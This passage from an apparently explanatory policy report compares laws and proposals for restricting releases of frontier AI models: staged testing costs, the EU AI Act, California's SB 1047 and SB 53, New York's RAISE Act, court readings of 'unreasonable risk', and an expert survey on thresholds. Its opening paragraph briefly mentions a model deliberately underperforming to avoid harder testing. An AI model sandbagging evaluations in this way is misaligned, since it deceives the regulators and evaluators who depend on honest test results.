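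Testing in stages could save a lot of money. Suppose the simple test costs $10,000 and the most realistic one $500,000, and four models in five clearly fail the simple test. The average cost per model would then be $110,000 instead of $500,000. However, a model that deliberately underperformed could avoid the harder test, so a regulator would need some way to detect this.

A company's size can also affect how much testing is proportionate, whereas HSE ignores ability to pay. Mougan and colleagues combine proportionality with precaution by giving considerable weight to continued testing until evaluators are confident in their estimate. They offer no formula for balancing a test's value against its burden and accept that the choice requires a value judgement.

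### "Unreasonable risk" in California and New York

Lawmakers in California and New York tried to ban releases that posed an "unreasonable risk", but neither ban became an enforceable law. California's bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of a very large model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Such harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500m of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models without considering whether people would use them in risky settings.

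New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes the critical harms covered by the ban as 100 serious injuries or $1bn in damages. AI companies urged the state to follow SB 53, a milder law that California had adopted after the veto. By December, negotiators had removed the ban and a requirement for detailed safety standards from the New York bill, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

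The final text has no such ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Cooley reports in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that the amended act also dropped the requirement for a yearly audit by an independent third party.

The legislature's statement of intent still contains some graded language. In the text published by the New York State Senate, lawmakers say safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". But a statement of intent does not impose a duty, so it would be a weak basis for stopping a release.

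### How a court might read "unreasonable"

Neither ban took effect, so no court has had to interpret one. A judge might have started with American injury law. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of that law, treats a risk as unreasonable if it outweighs what the law regards as the usefulness of the act. This test is close to the Hand formula and implies a required ratio of about 1. The usefulness of a release includes its benefits to users, so a court could count all the losses from restriction, not just the developer's.

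On that reading, releasing A, B or C would be unlawful. But the bans did not give a ratio, and a court that chose a ratio of 2 would let B's developer release its model. A developer might not learn which reading was correct until somebody sued.

Weighing could have made the seemingly binary bans graded in practice. In the earlier example of a three-month delay to release A, a court applying a required ratio of 1 would find an immediate release unreasonable, but not a release after one month.

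A court could also decide that costs are irrelevant. American chemicals law has used the phrase "unreasonable risk" both ways. In 1991, a federal appeals court struck down most of an asbestos ban, partly because the Environmental Protection Agency had not properly considered less burdensome options. In 2016, Congress told the agency to ignore costs when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk and to consider them only when choosing how to restrict it. A future AI law could be just as explicit about whether costs count and, if they do, could state the required ratio.

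Courts often look to industry practice when deciding what is reasonable, but it would be of limited help here. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most risk-management standards specific to AI were written for narrow systems, before general-purpose models appeared. The EU's Code might fill part of the gap, although an American court would not have to follow it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety chapter may indicate the norms that shape expectations worldwide.

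### The law in December 2026

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models before releasing them and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law does not prohibit dangerous releases or require an audit. It does prohibit large developers from breaking their own frameworks, so a company that has promised to withhold a model under certain conditions has a legal duty to do so. But the company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The maximum fine is $1m per violation, compared with the $200m that the developer of A would lose by restricting its model.

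New York's law is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). It also lets a new state office write rules, though the office would probably struggle to restore a ban that lawmakers deliberately removed. The original act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100m of computing. The final version uses California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

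The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

| Text | What makes restriction obligatory? | May costs or benefits count? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A request from the Commission, where necessary and appropriate | Yes, through proportionality | In force |
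| EU Code of Practice | The company's own finding that a systemic risk is unacceptable | Not among the listed considerations | Voluntary |
| California's SB 1047 | An unreasonable risk of critical harm | Probably | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53 | Only a promise in the company's own framework | If the framework allows it | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 text | An unreasonable risk of critical harm | Probably | Replaced |
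| New York's RAISE Act, final text | No general ban on dangerous releases | No test for release | Starts 1 January 2027 |

At the federal level, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses stronger language in its voluntary guidance. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) quote NIST's advice that developers should stop development and deployment when risks are unacceptable, for instance when "catastrophic risks are present", and resume only when they can manage the risks sufficiently. Read literally, the advice makes no exception for developers that find stopping too costly, but they can ignore it without breaking the law.

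### What experts want thresholds to do

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gives some idea of what specialists would prefer. Of the 379 people invited, 166 responded. Most of those invited belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, and the rest were other AI researchers. In autumn 2024, respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

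| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Panels of many stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Capability thresholds should show when a system needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
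| Capability thresholds should help decide whether to deploy a system | 0.79 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |

The experts did not want companies to set thresholds alone, which the EU's Code largely allows. They worried that conflicts of interest would affect the choice and that companies would play down risks to stay within the limits. They wanted outsiders to be able to check whether a system had crossed a threshold, a statement that received the survey's highest rating, 1.56.

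They also wanted compute thresholds to identify models for closer study and capability thresholds to determine each model's safeguards. They thought a company should pause development and deployment if it could not provide adequate safeguards (0.83). They agreed more strongly with pausing at a "red line", a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards (1.27).

The ratings support a combination of fixed limits and weighing. Respondents wanted an upper limit above which risks are unacceptable (1.25) and a lower one below which risks need no further reduction (0.91). Between the two, they thought companies should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90), which is essentially the British scheme. Yet the average rating was 0 on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically rule out deployment, mainly because risk estimates are unreliable.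 That average could mean that most respondents were unsure or that they were evenly split.

Respondents disagreed most about whether to define any thresholds by compute. Those from the private sector were slightly against using compute to select models for scrutiny (−0.17), while others favoured it (0.79). The private-sector group may have been very small. All five averages that the survey reports for it in such comparisons are multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests only about a dozen people. The survey also presupposed that thresholds were worth having and included no question about whether respondents agreed.

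### The case for each kind of law

Supporters of fixed triggers value predictability. In a public consultation held by Schuett and colleagues, 19 of 45 participants said that compute thresholds let authorities assess models before development and deployment. Others said that compute is easy to quantify and regulators can enforce a limit on it. A company knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use, so it can tell in advance which duties will apply, whereas an "unreasonable risk" is much harder to identify beforehand.

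But 25 participants called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 14 thought the thresholds would quickly go out of date. One warned that a threshold set too high would become "a decorative measure". A dangerous model could stay below the threshold because it was trained more efficiently or because a company designed it to.

Standards of reasonableness and proportionality can fit circumstances lawmakers did not foresee. If someone invents a cheap filter that blocks most attacks, releasing a model without it may become unreasonable even though the law has not changed. A developer also cannot excuse a danger it knew about by showing that its model was just below a numerical threshold. But a court might not apply the standard until after a catastrophe.

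A fixed threshold is easier to defend for deciding which models to assess than for deciding which to release, because an unnecessary assessment usually costs far less than an unnecessary ban. It is more important that the law allows the particular harm and cost to be weighed when the decision is whether to withhold a model, so it also matters more who weighs them. A developer that stands to lose $20bn by restricting C has a strong incentive to judge C's risks acceptable, and under the Code it makes that judgement before the regulator does.
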